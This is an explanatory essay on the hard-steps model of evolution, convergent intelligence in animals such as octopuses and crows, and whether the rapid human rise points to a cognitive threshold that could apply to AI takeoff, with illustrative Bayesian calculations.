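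Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take the earliest possible start of life to be 4.4 to 4.2 billion years ago, when the oceans formed. The evidence dates life to 4.1 to 3.5 billion years ago, eukaryotes to 1.9 to 1.6 billion, sex to about 1.2 billion and intelligence to roughly the present. For any set of average waiting times for these four transitions, the model gives the probability density of these dates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then correct for selection, as Spiegel and Turner did, by dividing by the chance that all four transitions finish before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

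As with the origin of life, when average waits get very long, the likelihood levels off at n!/T<sup>n</sup> rather than falling to zero. So the dates can't rule out a transition for being too improbable.

Their prior for each wait is log-uniform. The lower bound is the time a fast-growing bacterium needs to divide, and the upper bound can be extremely long. If a transition needs N yes-or-no features to come together at once, its chance is proportional to 2<sup>−N</sup>, and a few hundred such features would make the wait far longer than the age of the universe.

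Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the average waits probably exceed the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. They put substantial probability on intelligence arising on fewer than one habitable planet in 10<sup>24</sup>, in which case we are probably alone in the observable universe. They say the opposite conclusion would require very conservative priors, much earlier dates for the transitions, evidence that they happened more than once, or another explanation of why they took so long.

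A simple calculation shows how much of this comes from the prior. With a window of 5.5 billion years, the likelihood of the dates is 4!/5.5<sup>4</sup>, or 0.026, if all four steps are extremely hard, and 0.015 if each takes a billion years on average. The Bayes factor is only 1.7, about as weak as the 3:2 odds that Kipping found for slow intelligence. But if each step takes a billion years on average, about 80 per cent of planets like ours would complete all four in time, so the dates hardly help us tell whether the universe is full of intelligent life or we are alone. They do rule out much faster steps, since the dates would be some 10<sup>13</sup> times less probable if each step took 100 million years on average.

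Another test of the model is whether planets around red dwarfs can support complex life. The chance of completing n hard steps in time T grows as T<sup>n</sup>, so a window ten times as long would make four hard steps 10,000 times as likely. Red dwarfs, which make up about three quarters of all stars, shine far longer than the sun. If their planets could support complex life, most observers should eventually live there, and it would be odd that we don't. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that these planets are uninhabitable.

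### An independent reason to expect hard steps

Because the prior matters so much, it would help to have reasons, independent of dates, for thinking a step improbable. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) propose some in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*. They argue that the origins of the genetic code and symbolic language were much harder transitions than the rest.

Cells use the genetic code to translate genes into proteins, but the machinery that does this is itself built from instructions in the genes. Since the code is also useless without that machinery, evolution had to produce both together. Prokopenko and colleagues call this kind of transition an **algorithmic bottleneck**. It requires symbols that stand for functions, machinery that interprets them, and a loop in which the symbols help to specify or maintain the machinery.

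In their notation, a code C specifies an interpreter I = f(C), and the organism that the interpreter helps to build preserves the code, C = g(I). Evolution has to find a pair that satisfies both equations and stays stable despite noise. They argue from game theory that only a narrow set of paths may lead to such a pair, and that populations that stray from those paths are driven away from such a pair.

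They offer this as a conjecture. It explains why these transitions might be difficult but doesn't give a rate for either, so we can't tell whether the expected wait would be ten million years or 10<sup>100</sup>. The dates also don't fit well if these were the only two hard steps, because the first should have been equally likely to happen at any time before the second. The genetic code is older than the last common ancestor of all life, and if that ancestor lived 4.2 billion years ago, the code arose within the first 5 per cent or so of the time available. Language is consistent with the bound on recent steps, which allows one.

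### Why an event seen once need not be improbable

People who look for hard steps usually pick events that seem to have happened only once. Suppose an innovation arises once every 100 million years on average, and a billion years have passed since it first appeared. We would expect about ten more origins, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000. A single origin would therefore be strong evidence that the innovation is improbable, as long as nothing prevented repeats and we would have noticed them.

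In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) question both conditions. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*.

Evolutionary steps that seem to have happened only once may have happened more than once without leaving a trace. About 90 to 140 million years ago, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired a photosynthetic bacterium and began turning it into a part of its own cell. The ancestors of plants had done the same thing more than a billion years ago, and biologists had widely regarded that as a unique event. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If its line had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event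 had happened twice.

In 2006, the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found that supposedly unique innovations are significantly more likely than repeated ones to date from before 540 million years ago, as we would expect if evidence of repeats disappears over time.

The first success may also prevent others. Once an organism occupies a niche, newcomers that are worse at filling it can't compete. Early organisms may also have destroyed the conditions in which they arose. For example, life probably began without oxygen in the air, and photosynthesis later added it. If a first origin always blocks later ones, we will see exactly one whether the innovation is easy or hard, so the Bayes factor between easy and hard is 1.

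There has hardly been time for human-level intelligence to evolve again. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. Even if such intelligence arose once every 10 million years on average, the chance of it arising again in that time would be only 3 per cent. Humans have also become the dominant tool-users and may have driven the Neanderthals to extinction, although researchers disagree about that. So the absence of a second technological species is weak evidence about how hard it was for the first to evolve.

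### Did the planet cause the delay?

Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves easily, partly because he could see no reason for it to have taken so long. Mills and colleagues reply that geologists can easily give one. For most of its history the Earth had too little oxygen for animals like us, whereas the hard-steps model assumes that each step has a constant chance of happening once the previous step is complete.

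| Step | What it needs | When the Earth provided it |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Oceans, and an end to sterilising impacts | 4.5 to 3.9 billion years ago |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | Possibly seas cooler than about 70°C | Disputed |
| Eukaryotic cells | 0.001 to 0.4% of present oxygen | By about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1 to 1% of present oxygen | Disputed |
| Humans | 53 to 59% of present oxygen | About 400 million years ago |

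Mills and colleagues base their oxygen figure for humans on the air at the highest permanent settlements. Open fires need more oxygen, about 88 per cent of the present level. On this account, the planet was unsuitable for us for the first 91 per cent of its history, and each step may have followed fairly readily once conditions allowed it.

Whether humans arrived late depends on when the window for them to evolve opened and when it will close. If it opened 400 million years ago and closes a billion years from now, we arrived less than a third of the way through. In that case, the date isn't evidence of a hard final step, but it doesn't rule one out, because it favours an average wait of 400 million years over an extremely long one by a factor of only 1.3.

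The weak point is that oxygen might have built up by luck. Mills and colleagues argue that it was bound to build up once photosynthesis had evolved, but they admit that if this was unlikely in the time available, there would still be hard steps, and they would be geological. They also say that they have formulated an alternative to the hard-steps model but have not falsified it.

Carter's coincidence also reappears, now between the time a planet needs to build up oxygen and the lifetime of its star. Nothing obvious connects the two, so it is still surprising that the oxygen build-up took so much of the star's lifetime. But a coincidence of this size isn't extraordinary. It had a prior probability of 7 per cent in the earlier example, and good geological evidence for the delay could easily outweigh that.

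Watson also discusses the idea that the environment caused the delay, but he gives three reasons for keeping the hard-steps hypothesis. It explains both why we see no aliens and the coincidence, and it predicts that the most difficult stages are spread fairly evenly over the Earth's history, as they seem to be.

The even spacing of the candidates is weaker evidence for hard steps than it looks. Watson requires candidates to be well spaced, so the spacing of those that remain partly reflects how he chose them. Real hard steps would also be less regular than the averages suggest. If five random gaps make up a period, the longest takes up 46 per cent of it on average and the shortest 4 per cent. Mills and colleagues find that the longest gap among the five popular candidates is only two or three times the shortest.

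Watson accepts that conditions on the planet delayed evolution, and his model includes the delays. About half a billion years passed between the origin of oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the rise of oxygen, and more than a billion between the first eukaryotes and the spread of large animals. If such delays take up 1.5 billion of the 5.5 billion years, 4 billion are left for steps that depend on chance. The 1.1 billion years still ahead then fit two or three hard steps instead of four, which agrees with Watson's result. He thinks oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a good candidate for a hard step and that eukaryotes may be another.

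Astronomers may be able to test these ideas with telescopes that analyse the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If Watson is right, they may find planets with air like the early Earth's, where simple life produces no lasting oxygen, but probably none with air like the Earth's over the last two billion years. Mills and colleagues expect both kinds to be common, with the oxygen-rich atmospheres on the older planets.

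## Do other clever animals enlarge the sample?

Our own past must contain whatever human intelligence required, however improbable it was. But we were not guaranteed to find complex cognition in crows or octopuses. If complex cognition evolved in animals that are not our ancestors, those cases are ordinary evidence about how easily it evolves.

People could also have evolved just as well without the echolocating animals in Shulman and Bostrom's example, such as bats. They extend the reasoning to **convergent evolution**, the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages. Even a trait that we needed had to evolve only once on Earth, so a second origin is also evidence about how easily it evolves.

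Suppose thirty lineages descend from the first animals with nervous systems, and each has the same chance q of evolving complex cognition. We would see our own lineage succeed whatever q is, so under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the observer class, only the other 29 are evidence about q. If q is one in a million, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 1 in 34,000. If q is 1 in 29, the chance is 64 per cent. Finding complex cognition in at least one other lineage therefore favours the higher value of q by a factor of about 22,000.

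The lineages that failed are also evidence. If q were one half, the chance of only one of the 29 succeeding would be about 1 in 18 million. So complex cognition could be unlikely in any one lineage but still likely to appear somewhere on a planet with many lineages.

Traits that evolved outside our ancestry aren't completely free of the selection effect, because they can depend on things we also needed. Bats inherited nerves from an ancestor they share with us, so we can't use the evolution of echolocation to estimate how improbable nerves were.

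### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Shulman and Bostrom discuss three kinds of animal whose lines split from ours at very different times:

| Animal | Last ancestor shared with humans | Some of what it does |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Remember, signal visually, use tools |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Make tools, deceive rivals to protect stored food |
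| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Use tools, judge numbers, recognise themselves in mirrors |

The ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Nematodes and earthworms descend from it too. Octopuses still have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles do, and Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports that they have unscrewed jar lids and carried shells as shields. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

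Shulman and Bostrom conclude that clever animals such as crows and elephants are evidence against any extreme difficulty in evolving complex brains like these animals' from primitive nervous systems. Without knowing about them, someone might have suspected that memory, learning and tool use were the main obstacle to human intelligence.

How much this should reassure anyone depends on where else the difficulty might be. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that intelligence is easy to evolve, and a 50 per cent chance that exactly one of five stages is extremely hard, with each stage equally likely to be the hard one. Ruling out one stage lowers the probability that intelligence is hard to evolve from 50 to 44 per cent, and raises the probability that any given remaining stage is the hard one from 10 to 11 per cent.

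Shulman describes three remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once nervous systems exist. There may be a hard step between the abilities of these animals and ours. Or the common ancestor may, by extraordinary luck, have had a kind of brain that evolution could easily extend.

### How separate are the lineages?

Crows, octopuses and elephants each evolved separately from us for only part of our history. Crows and humans shared every ancestor until roughly 300 million years ago, so crows provide no evidence about how hard any earlier step was. Of the three, only octopuses provide evidence about the 260 million years or so before that. Elephants add a separate case only for the last 100 million years.

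Biologists have disagreed about whether birds and mammals are separate cases even for the time since the split. Mammals have a neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons that supports reasoning and, in people, language. Birds have clusters of neurons instead, so early twentieth-century anatomists supposed that much of bird behaviour was reflex. In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten traced the wiring of one such region, the dorsal ventricular ridge, and found circuits like those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. The anatomist Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the two structures grow from different parts of the pallium, a region found in all vertebrate brains. He concluded that they had evolved separately.

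Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025), tested this by tracking when and where the neurons form. They injected chick embryos at three stages with a chemical that labels newly made cells, then checked where the labelled neurons ended up. In both birds and mammals, the circuit has separate neurons for receiving sensory information, integrating it and sending the result out of the pallium. The receiving neurons form first in the chick's ridge, but in mice other neurons form before them and the integrating neurons form last. A single parent cell in a mouse can produce every type of neuron in the circuit, whereas a bird needs at least two kinds of parent cell in different places.

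Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits probably evolved separately and became similar because they do similar work. This assumes that a circuit inherited from a common ancestor would still develop the same way in each species. They support this assumption with the cerebellum, where the same labelling method had shown neurons forming in nearly the same order across species. But they admit that their method can't definitively rule out a shared origin. A circuit could stay the same because it is useful, even as the way embryos build it changes.

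Two other studies published at the same time found a mixture of old and new parts. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* compares cells from chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which damp other neurons' activity, with the other animals, but the excitatory types have diverged, except in the hippocampus. Neuroscience News' *AI Reveals How Brain Cells Evolved Over 320 Million Years* describes the other study, which used deep-learning models to compare the genetic switches that define cell types in humans, mice and chickens. Some switches had barely changed since the common ancestor and others had diverged.

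Experts still disagree about what this means for the old dispute. Of the three Quanta Magazine asked, one sided with Puelles, another thought the results were closer to Karten's ideas, and a third said both men were right.

Two 2026 papers add to the evidence for shared parts. In *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs*, He, Streelman and Qiu (2026) compared about 300,000 forebrain cells from eleven vertebrates, from lampreys to humans. Cells of the same type in different species generally differed less than cells of different types, even after some 500 million years of evolution. In *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, Jiménez, Moreno-Cerdá and colleagues (2026) studied turtles and geckos and concluded that several regions of the pallium, including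 the ridge, probably already existed in the ancestor of mammals, birds and reptiles. They say the rival schemes for matching bird and mammal regions are still under discussion.

These findings are compatible with separate evolution of the circuits. Bats and birds evolved wings separately, but both built them from an inherited forelimb. Likewise, birds seem to be a second case of this kind of circuit evolving, but not of its cells and regions evolving. The experiments were on sensory circuits in chicks, mice and geckos, so they don't directly show how planning or tool use evolved. If Karten turned out to be right, birds would add less to the sample, but that wouldn't change what octopuses add.

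### Luck that every lineage shares

Octopuses are the most independent of the three cases, but they think with neurons too. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, so they could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. The common ancestor may also have had some less obvious mechanism that was both essential to later intelligence and extremely improbable. In the same way, eyes evolved in many lineages and differ greatly, but they all use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, such as PAX6, which the common ancestor already had.

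Finding more examples of clever animals descended from the same ancestor wouldn't help with this problem. If that ancestor was lucky, all its descendants benefited, so ten successes would be no more surprising than two. Only a case that began without the ancestor's traits would be a real test.

Whether this luck matters for AI depends on whether it produced something that AI engineers would also have to invent. They don't have to invent the cell. Shulman and Bostrom are less sure about neurons, because computer models predict how neurons behave impressively well but might still leave out something subtle and important. They think the evidence from convergence remains quite significant if most of the innovations that matter for AI came after the first nervous systems.

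The lineages also shared a planet, so the same event could have led to larger brains in several of them. One suggestion is that dinosaurs held back the evolution of larger brains, and that birds, elephants and primates were able to evolve them once most dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago. This relies on old fossil estimates, in which brain size relative to body size hardly grew during the age of the dinosaurs and began to rise soon afterwards. Too few fossils of octopuses' soft bodies survive to show whether their brains followed the same pattern.

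If the suggestion is right, ravens and elephants don't show that clever animals would have evolved without the extinction of the dinosaurs. Planets with clever animals might then be rare, because the disaster had to be severe enough to kill the dinosaurs but not the ancestors of the animals that replaced them. But brain growth in several lineages after the extinction would still suggest that larger brains were fairly easy to evolve once conditions allowed. Engineers building AI don't need a mass extinction, so this kind of luck is a weaker objection to the argument about AI than luck in the design of neurons. Shulman and Bostrom make much the same point about the Earth's geology and its place in the Solar System.

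### Brains that may not extend

Similar behaviour can come from very different mechanisms. Chess programs beat people at chess, but programmers can't easily adapt the programs' methods to other tasks. Shulman and Bostrom warn that octopus or crow brains might likewise work in ways that evolution could not have developed into human-level thought. If so, how easily those brains evolved is weak evidence of how hard it was for ours to evolve.

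This caveat conflicts with the need for independent cases. The longer ago an animal's line split from ours, the more independent a case it is, but the less reason we have to expect its brain to work like ours. Octopuses split from our line earliest, and their cognitive structures look nothing like ours. Elephants share the general mammalian brain plan with us because we both inherited it from the same ancestors.

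Birds may avoid part of this conflict if their circuits evolved separately and ended up similar. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four convergently evolved features of bird brains that may be necessary for complex cognition: many neurons in the parts of the pallium that combine information, a dense supply of dopamine to those parts, a region resembling the mammalian prefrontal cortex, and activity patterns that support working memory. If only a few brain designs can make a vertebrate clever, bird cognition is better evidence about the route our own ancestors took. It still doesn't show that bird brains could have evolved human-level intelligence.

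### Why no second species builds telescopes

No animal outside the human line has produced anything like human technology. This looks like evidence that human-level intelligence doesn't evolve easily from abilities like those of crows or elephants. If it did, one might expect it to have appeared several times.

Shulman and Bostrom answer that the first technological species may stop others from arising, just as the first organism in a niche can keep newcomers out. If such preemption is usual, most technological species will find no equals on their planet, even where such intelligence evolves easily.

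Suppose that in an easy world, twenty lineages on each planet would eventually produce a technological species if nothing stopped them, while in a hard world at most one would. Suppose also that we are a random draw from all the technological species that arise. If earlier species never stopped later ones, one technological species in twenty would be the first on its planet in the easy world, while all of them would be in the hard world. Finding no predecessor would then favour the hard world by a factor of 20. If the first species always stops the rest, every technological species is the first on its planet in both worlds, and the factor drops to 1.

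This works only if preemption is common. If the first species stopped the others on 90 per cent of easy planets, the remaining 10 per cent would still contain about two thirds of all the technological species, and the factor would be about 3, which is still weak evidence and would make little difference to anyone who already had a firm opinion.

A species that couldn't make technology might not preempt other intelligent species. Shulman and Bostrom note that most of the clever animals they discuss can manipulate objects well enough to use tools, with whales and dolphins as possible exceptions. If human-level thought evolved easily in animals without hands or anything similar, we might expect to share the planet with such a species. The lack of one is therefore slightly better evidence that such thought is hard to evolve than the lack of a rival civilisation is.

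Neanderthals come closest to a second case, but they inherited nearly everything that led to human intelligence from ancestors they shared with us. We therefore still have a sample of one for the transition from complex animal cognition to human-level thought. The timing argument suggests that at most one hard step has happened since our line split from the chimpanzees', but we can't check how hard such a step would be against another lineage, because no other has made that transition independently.

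## Does the speed of the human rise point to a threshold in intelligence?

The speed of the transition to human-level thought may still be evidence about what caused it. Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, yet only humans have been to the moon. One explanation is the **threshold hypothesis**, which holds that past some point, a small improvement in cognition yields a very large gain in capability. If that is true of minds in general, an AI system might improve slowly for years and then become far more capable after one more modest improvement.

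### How Yudkowsky's argument developed

In *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines two observers who have watched the history of life but never come across intelligence. They disagree about what the first hominids with language might do. The Skeptic reasons that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of the hominids' DNA, so they should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. The Believer replies that the returns on brain complexity might be discontinuous, in which case chimpanzees won't keep up.

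When the Skeptic asks why, the Believer suggests several reasons. Learning might compound as a child grows up. Slightly better abstraction might make the search for ideas much faster. A brain might become powerful enough to control itself. There might be a "critical threshold" in the nature of cognition, so that one missing part makes the difference between walking and flying. Or hominids might have started a long series of genetic changes that chimpanzees never began. The threshold is only one of these possibilities, and the Believer adds that they might all be true.

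In a post the next day, Yudkowsky guessed that there had been a series of changes, which he called a cascade. Modelling other minds might have led to self-modelling, then to language, then to politics and stronger selection for outwitting rivals. A cascade can look like a jump in the historical record even if natural selection works at the same pace throughout. For example, ten improvements that each raise ability by 60 per cent together multiply it by about 110, although none is remarkable alone. He noted that he was working from "a sample size of one".

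He was cautious about the threshold too. In 2008 he wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees only "lightly suggests" one, because the two lines have been separate long enough for a good deal of complex adaptation. He cited two points in favour of a threshold, the similar anatomy of the two brains and the sudden improvement in human artefacts a few tens of thousands of years ago. But he pointed out that evolution can't literally add a last missing part to a machine designed around it, since every earlier brain had to work without that part.

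In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky relies more on a different feature of the record, the apparent lack of diminishing returns in hominid evolution. He argues that evolution didn't need ten times as long for each further improvement to the brain. He also thinks better algorithms, rather than brain size, account for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He reasons that if quadrupling the brain of *Australopithecus*, an extinct relative of ours, had been enough to produce a human, evolution would have done so much sooner, because organs can change size quickly under strong selection.

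The argument's current form appears in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky's 2025 book with the AI researcher Nate Soares. It describes our brain as a larger and slightly upgraded version of the chimpanzee's, with no extra module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew and improved gradually, and this was enough to open a huge gap in what the two species can do. The threshold is therefore in the effects of intelligence, and crossing it didn't require a sudden change in the brain.

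Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. Yudkowsky had earlier described the first reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. It ran with k at 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. With k at 0.9994, the reaction would have died out, though the uranium would have behaved the same way.

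They admit that nobody knows what the human threshold was. It might have been communication, the grasp of abstract concepts that makes communication valuable, or a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough at once. They also concede that language and science might not be thresholds for AI, because AI systems have had some knowledge of both from the start.

The 2013 and 2025 versions differ in how much they emphasize size versus algorithms. If our ancestors' gains in intelligence came mostly from bigger brains, AI developers might cross a similar threshold just by building a bigger system, but if the gains came mostly from better algorithms, developers would have to discover better algorithms first.

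### Was evolution selecting for intelligence?

Christiano explains the speed of the human rise differently. Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument* traces his explanation to a 2018 blog post of his and credits the AI researcher Richard Ngo with naming the argument in 2020. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo quotes the argument at length and examines it.

Christiano argues that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees mainly for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, since their success depends on other things. There may therefore be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at all three but that selection did little to favour. The value of a skill can change quickly as a species and its environment change, and selection for it can then begin quite suddenly.

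Selection also works mainly on individuals. A group that shares knowledge may do extremely well, but a person who passes on what they know barely benefits from doing so. Their great-grandchildren will benefit, but selection can't favor a trait for benefits that haven't happened yet.

A feature often improves quickly once someone starts trying to improve it. Suppose a company has spent decades making its vans cheaper, and then its customers start asking for quiet ones. The engineers might halve the noise within a year, because all the easy improvements are still available, while the price keeps falling as slowly as before. Christiano thinks human intelligence improved quickly for the same reason. AI developers are always trying to make their systems more useful, so he expects usefulness to improve gradually, like the price of the vans.

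Like the threshold hypothesis, this explanation allows a few simple changes to an ape to have enormous effects. But Christiano thinks those changes would have come earlier, with smaller effects at each stage, if selection had favoured useful minds all along. Yudkowsky had allowed for something similar in 2008. He wrote that if the last change was one of motivation, such as greater curiosity, we shouldn't expect AI to repeat the jump, but we should expect it to be effective at an earlier stage than our ancestors were.

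To test the explanation, Ngo asks why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching, when chimpanzees have fairly good general and social abilities. He considers three answers and gives each a very rough probability of being the most important:

| Why animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability | What he thinks it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't very useful until other abilities are near the human level | 40% | Capability might rise quickly |
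| It would be useful, but selection doesn't directly favour it | 45% | Fits Christiano's explanation best |
| It is too complex to acquire without those other abilities | 15% | Capability might rise quickly |

For the first answer, he cites experiments by Lewis and Laland which suggest that culture becomes exponentially more useful as copying becomes more accurate. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, a chain of learners lasts 1/(1 − p) links on average. Raising p from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the average length from 10 to 20 links, and raising it to 99 per cent gives 100. Small, steady improvements in memory or attention could therefore sharply increase what a group can preserve.

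Ngo also doubts the second answer. Many animals behave altruistically, probably because such behaviour began among relatives and then spread, and language might have started in the same way. If simple culture would have been even more useful to chimpanzees, it is odd that this didn't happen with them. He still considers this answer the most likely, because he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

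*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* contains a more general reply, that evolution worked in essentially the same way throughout the history of mammals. But Christiano's claim is about which traits selection favoured, not how selection works. The same paper says that selection pressures were probably increasing during hominid history, which is close to what his argument requires.

Even if Christiano is right about evolution, AI developers might make similar oversights. Ngo recalls that the field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. He doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for an ape. Developers might also train systems on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that more useful abilities follow, in which case usefulness would again be a by-product.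 Ngo thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement to AI. He finds Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing, and examining it moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

### Did learning begin to accumulate?

Another explanation is that people began to keep what earlier generations had learned. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* names symbolic language and cumulative technological innovation as the ways humans differ from chimpanzees. Pope tries to calculate how much this accumulation sped up human progress.

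Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies. If people pass on one part in 10,000 of what they learn, each generation keeps the equivalent of about 120,000 updates, compared with one update by natural selection. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. On his account, brains improved smoothly all along, but the improvements didn't matter much until culture allowed learning to build up across generations.

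The calculation treats one brain update, which takes half a second, as equal to one generation of natural selection. Pope thinks the brain update is probably worth more. But a generation of selection tests every member of a species at once and can shift thousands of genes, while people learn nothing new in most half-seconds of experience. The fraction of learning that survives is also a guess. If a brain update is worth a thousandth of a generation of selection and one part in a million of learning survives, culture is only about 1.2 times as fast as evolution.

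Human history suggests that the factor hasn't always been 100,000. At that rate, our species would have gone through the equivalent of 30 billion years of evolution in its 300,000 years. Yet people only began farming about 12,000 years ago. For the first 96 per cent of our history, either much less learning survived or what survived was much less useful.

This doesn't refute the cultural explanation, because the rate at which culture accumulates can rise. Yudkowsky describes how farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and records to writing, while food surpluses allowed some people to spend their lives on one subject. None of this required better brains. Culture is therefore a good explanation for the last 12,000 years, which include most of what makes the human record look so sudden. It is less clear what culture explains about the period before that.

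Defenders of a threshold can reply that culture needs an explanation too. Chimpanzees also learn throughout their lives, so something about human brains must have allowed us to keep more of what we learned. One possible explanation is that skills spread like a chain reaction. Suppose each person who knows a skill teaches it to m others, and each of them learns it with probability p. The number of people who know it then changes by a factor of k = mp each generation. If 100 people know a skill and k is 0.99, it will probably have died out after 500 generations, or 10,000 years. If k is 1.01, about 14,500 people will know it by then. A slight improvement in learning can therefore determine whether a species accumulates culture at all.

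On that view, the cultural explanation includes a threshold in how much knowledge a population can retain, rather than in what one person can work out. This matters for AI because a system with access to human knowledge is already past the point where knowledge starts to accumulate.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* argues that individual minds also matter, since no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual output. It also cites a chess match that Garry Kasparov won against a team called The World. But the person compared with the chimpanzees grew up with language and other people's ideas, and Kasparov had studied generations of earlier games. The comparisons show that pooling weaker minds is a poor substitute for a better one, but they don't show how much of the better mind's ability came from culture.

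In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Hanson gives another reason why the gap between humans and chimpanzees became so wide. Genes rarely cross between species, so once our ancestors had made some key improvement to their brains, chimpanzees could not acquire it. Within our own species, people could copy each other's innovations, which limited how far any one group could pull ahead.

### Comparing the likelihoods

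Everyone in this dispute accepts that the human rise was fast by evolutionary standards, so the question is how much more likely such a rise would be with a threshold than without one. Here, "threshold" means a threshold in what a single mind can do, because a broader definition might also include the cultural explanation.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30 per cent prior for a threshold. They think a rise as abrupt as ours had a probability of 0.9 if there is one and 0.6 if there isn't:

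P(threshold | abrupt rise) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.69 = 39%

The Bayes factor is 1.5, so the human record raises this forecaster's probability of a threshold from 30 to 39 per cent. Even if a threshold had made an abrupt rise certain, that probability would reach only 42 per cent, because the forecaster gives an abrupt rise a 0.6 probability without a threshold. That figure is high because Christiano's explanation and the cultural one also predict an abrupt rise.

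One can get the same 0.6 by dividing the remaining 70 per cent between those two explanations and the hypothesis that ability and achievement both rise steadily:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of an abrupt rise | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in individual minds | 30% | 0.9 | 39% |
| Late selection or accumulating culture | 42% | 0.9 | 55% |
| Steady rise in ability and achievement | 28% | 0.15 | 6% |

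The observation is strong evidence against the steady hypothesis, but it does not favour either of the remaining two. A forecaster who did not know of the rival explanations, and who put the whole 70 per cent on a steady rise, would have ended up 72 per cent confident in a threshold. An argument that compares a threshold only with steady progress will therefore greatly overstate how strongly the record supports a threshold.

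To decide between a threshold and its rival explanations, a forecaster needs evidence on which their predictions differ. Breeding chimpanzees for cultural skills, as Ngo imagines, could in principle provide it. Under steady selection, smooth improvement in those skills would favour Christiano's explanation, while a sudden jump after a long period of slow progress would favour some kind of threshold.

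### Would any technological species see a sudden rise?

The 0.6 may be too low. Pope writes that if each new learner starts from scratch and its learning then disappears, the process "would necessarily experience a sharp left turn" once learners can build on their predecessors' progress. He doesn't apply this to what other technological species would see in their own past, but the argument extends naturally:

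1. Only a species that can date fossils and compare brains can ask how abruptly it rose. That requires a great deal of accumulated culture.
2. Culture changes much faster than genes. Once it begins to accumulate quickly, a species needs little evolutionary time to reach that level of science.
3. People are likely to ask the question soon after they become able to, so the period of rapid change will still be a tiny part of their past.

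If these premises hold, almost any first technological species will see an abrupt rise in its past, whether or not there is a threshold in individual minds. Suppose brains on a planet improve smoothly for 500 million years before culture starts to accumulate. If the inhabitants then need 300,000 years to develop geology, their cultural history will take up 0.06 per cent of the total time. If they need a hundred times as long, it will still take up only about 6 per cent.

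They would probably also find that their closest living relatives were far behind. Suppose two lineages are improving at the same steady pace, but one is a million years ahead. The leading species could develop science before its relative had begun to accumulate culture, and might then stop it from catching up. We should therefore expect a huge gap in achievement between similar brains even without a threshold in what those brains can do.

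This selection effect concerns when observers ask the question, not whether they exist. SSA and SIA therefore give the same result, as long as a threshold would not change how common technological species are.

Suppose the probability that the human rise looks abrupt in hindsight is 0.99 if intelligence has a threshold and 0.95 if it doesn't. The Bayes factor is then 1.04, and the forecaster who began with a 30 per cent probability of a threshold would end up at 31 per cent. The closer the two likelihoods are, the closer the factor is to 1 and the less the human record should change the forecast.

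The weakest premise is that culture, once it begins to accumulate, soon accumulates quickly. At first, so little learning might be passed on that brains and culture have to improve together for tens of millions of years, with each slightly better brain retaining slightly more. On a planet where this happened, the inhabitants would find a long record of gradually improving tools and several related species at different stages. If technology commonly develops this way, our own abrupt record is some evidence for a threshold after all. The difference between the 0.6 and the 0.95 comes mainly from how common one assumes this slow path to be.

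The argument also does not weaken other evidence for a threshold. If neuroscientists found that one small change in wiring greatly improved people's reasoning, even when they had no more knowledge, the finding would be just as strong evidence as before, because a technological species would not necessarily discover such a thing about itself.

### Easy steps, hard steps and sharp takeoffs

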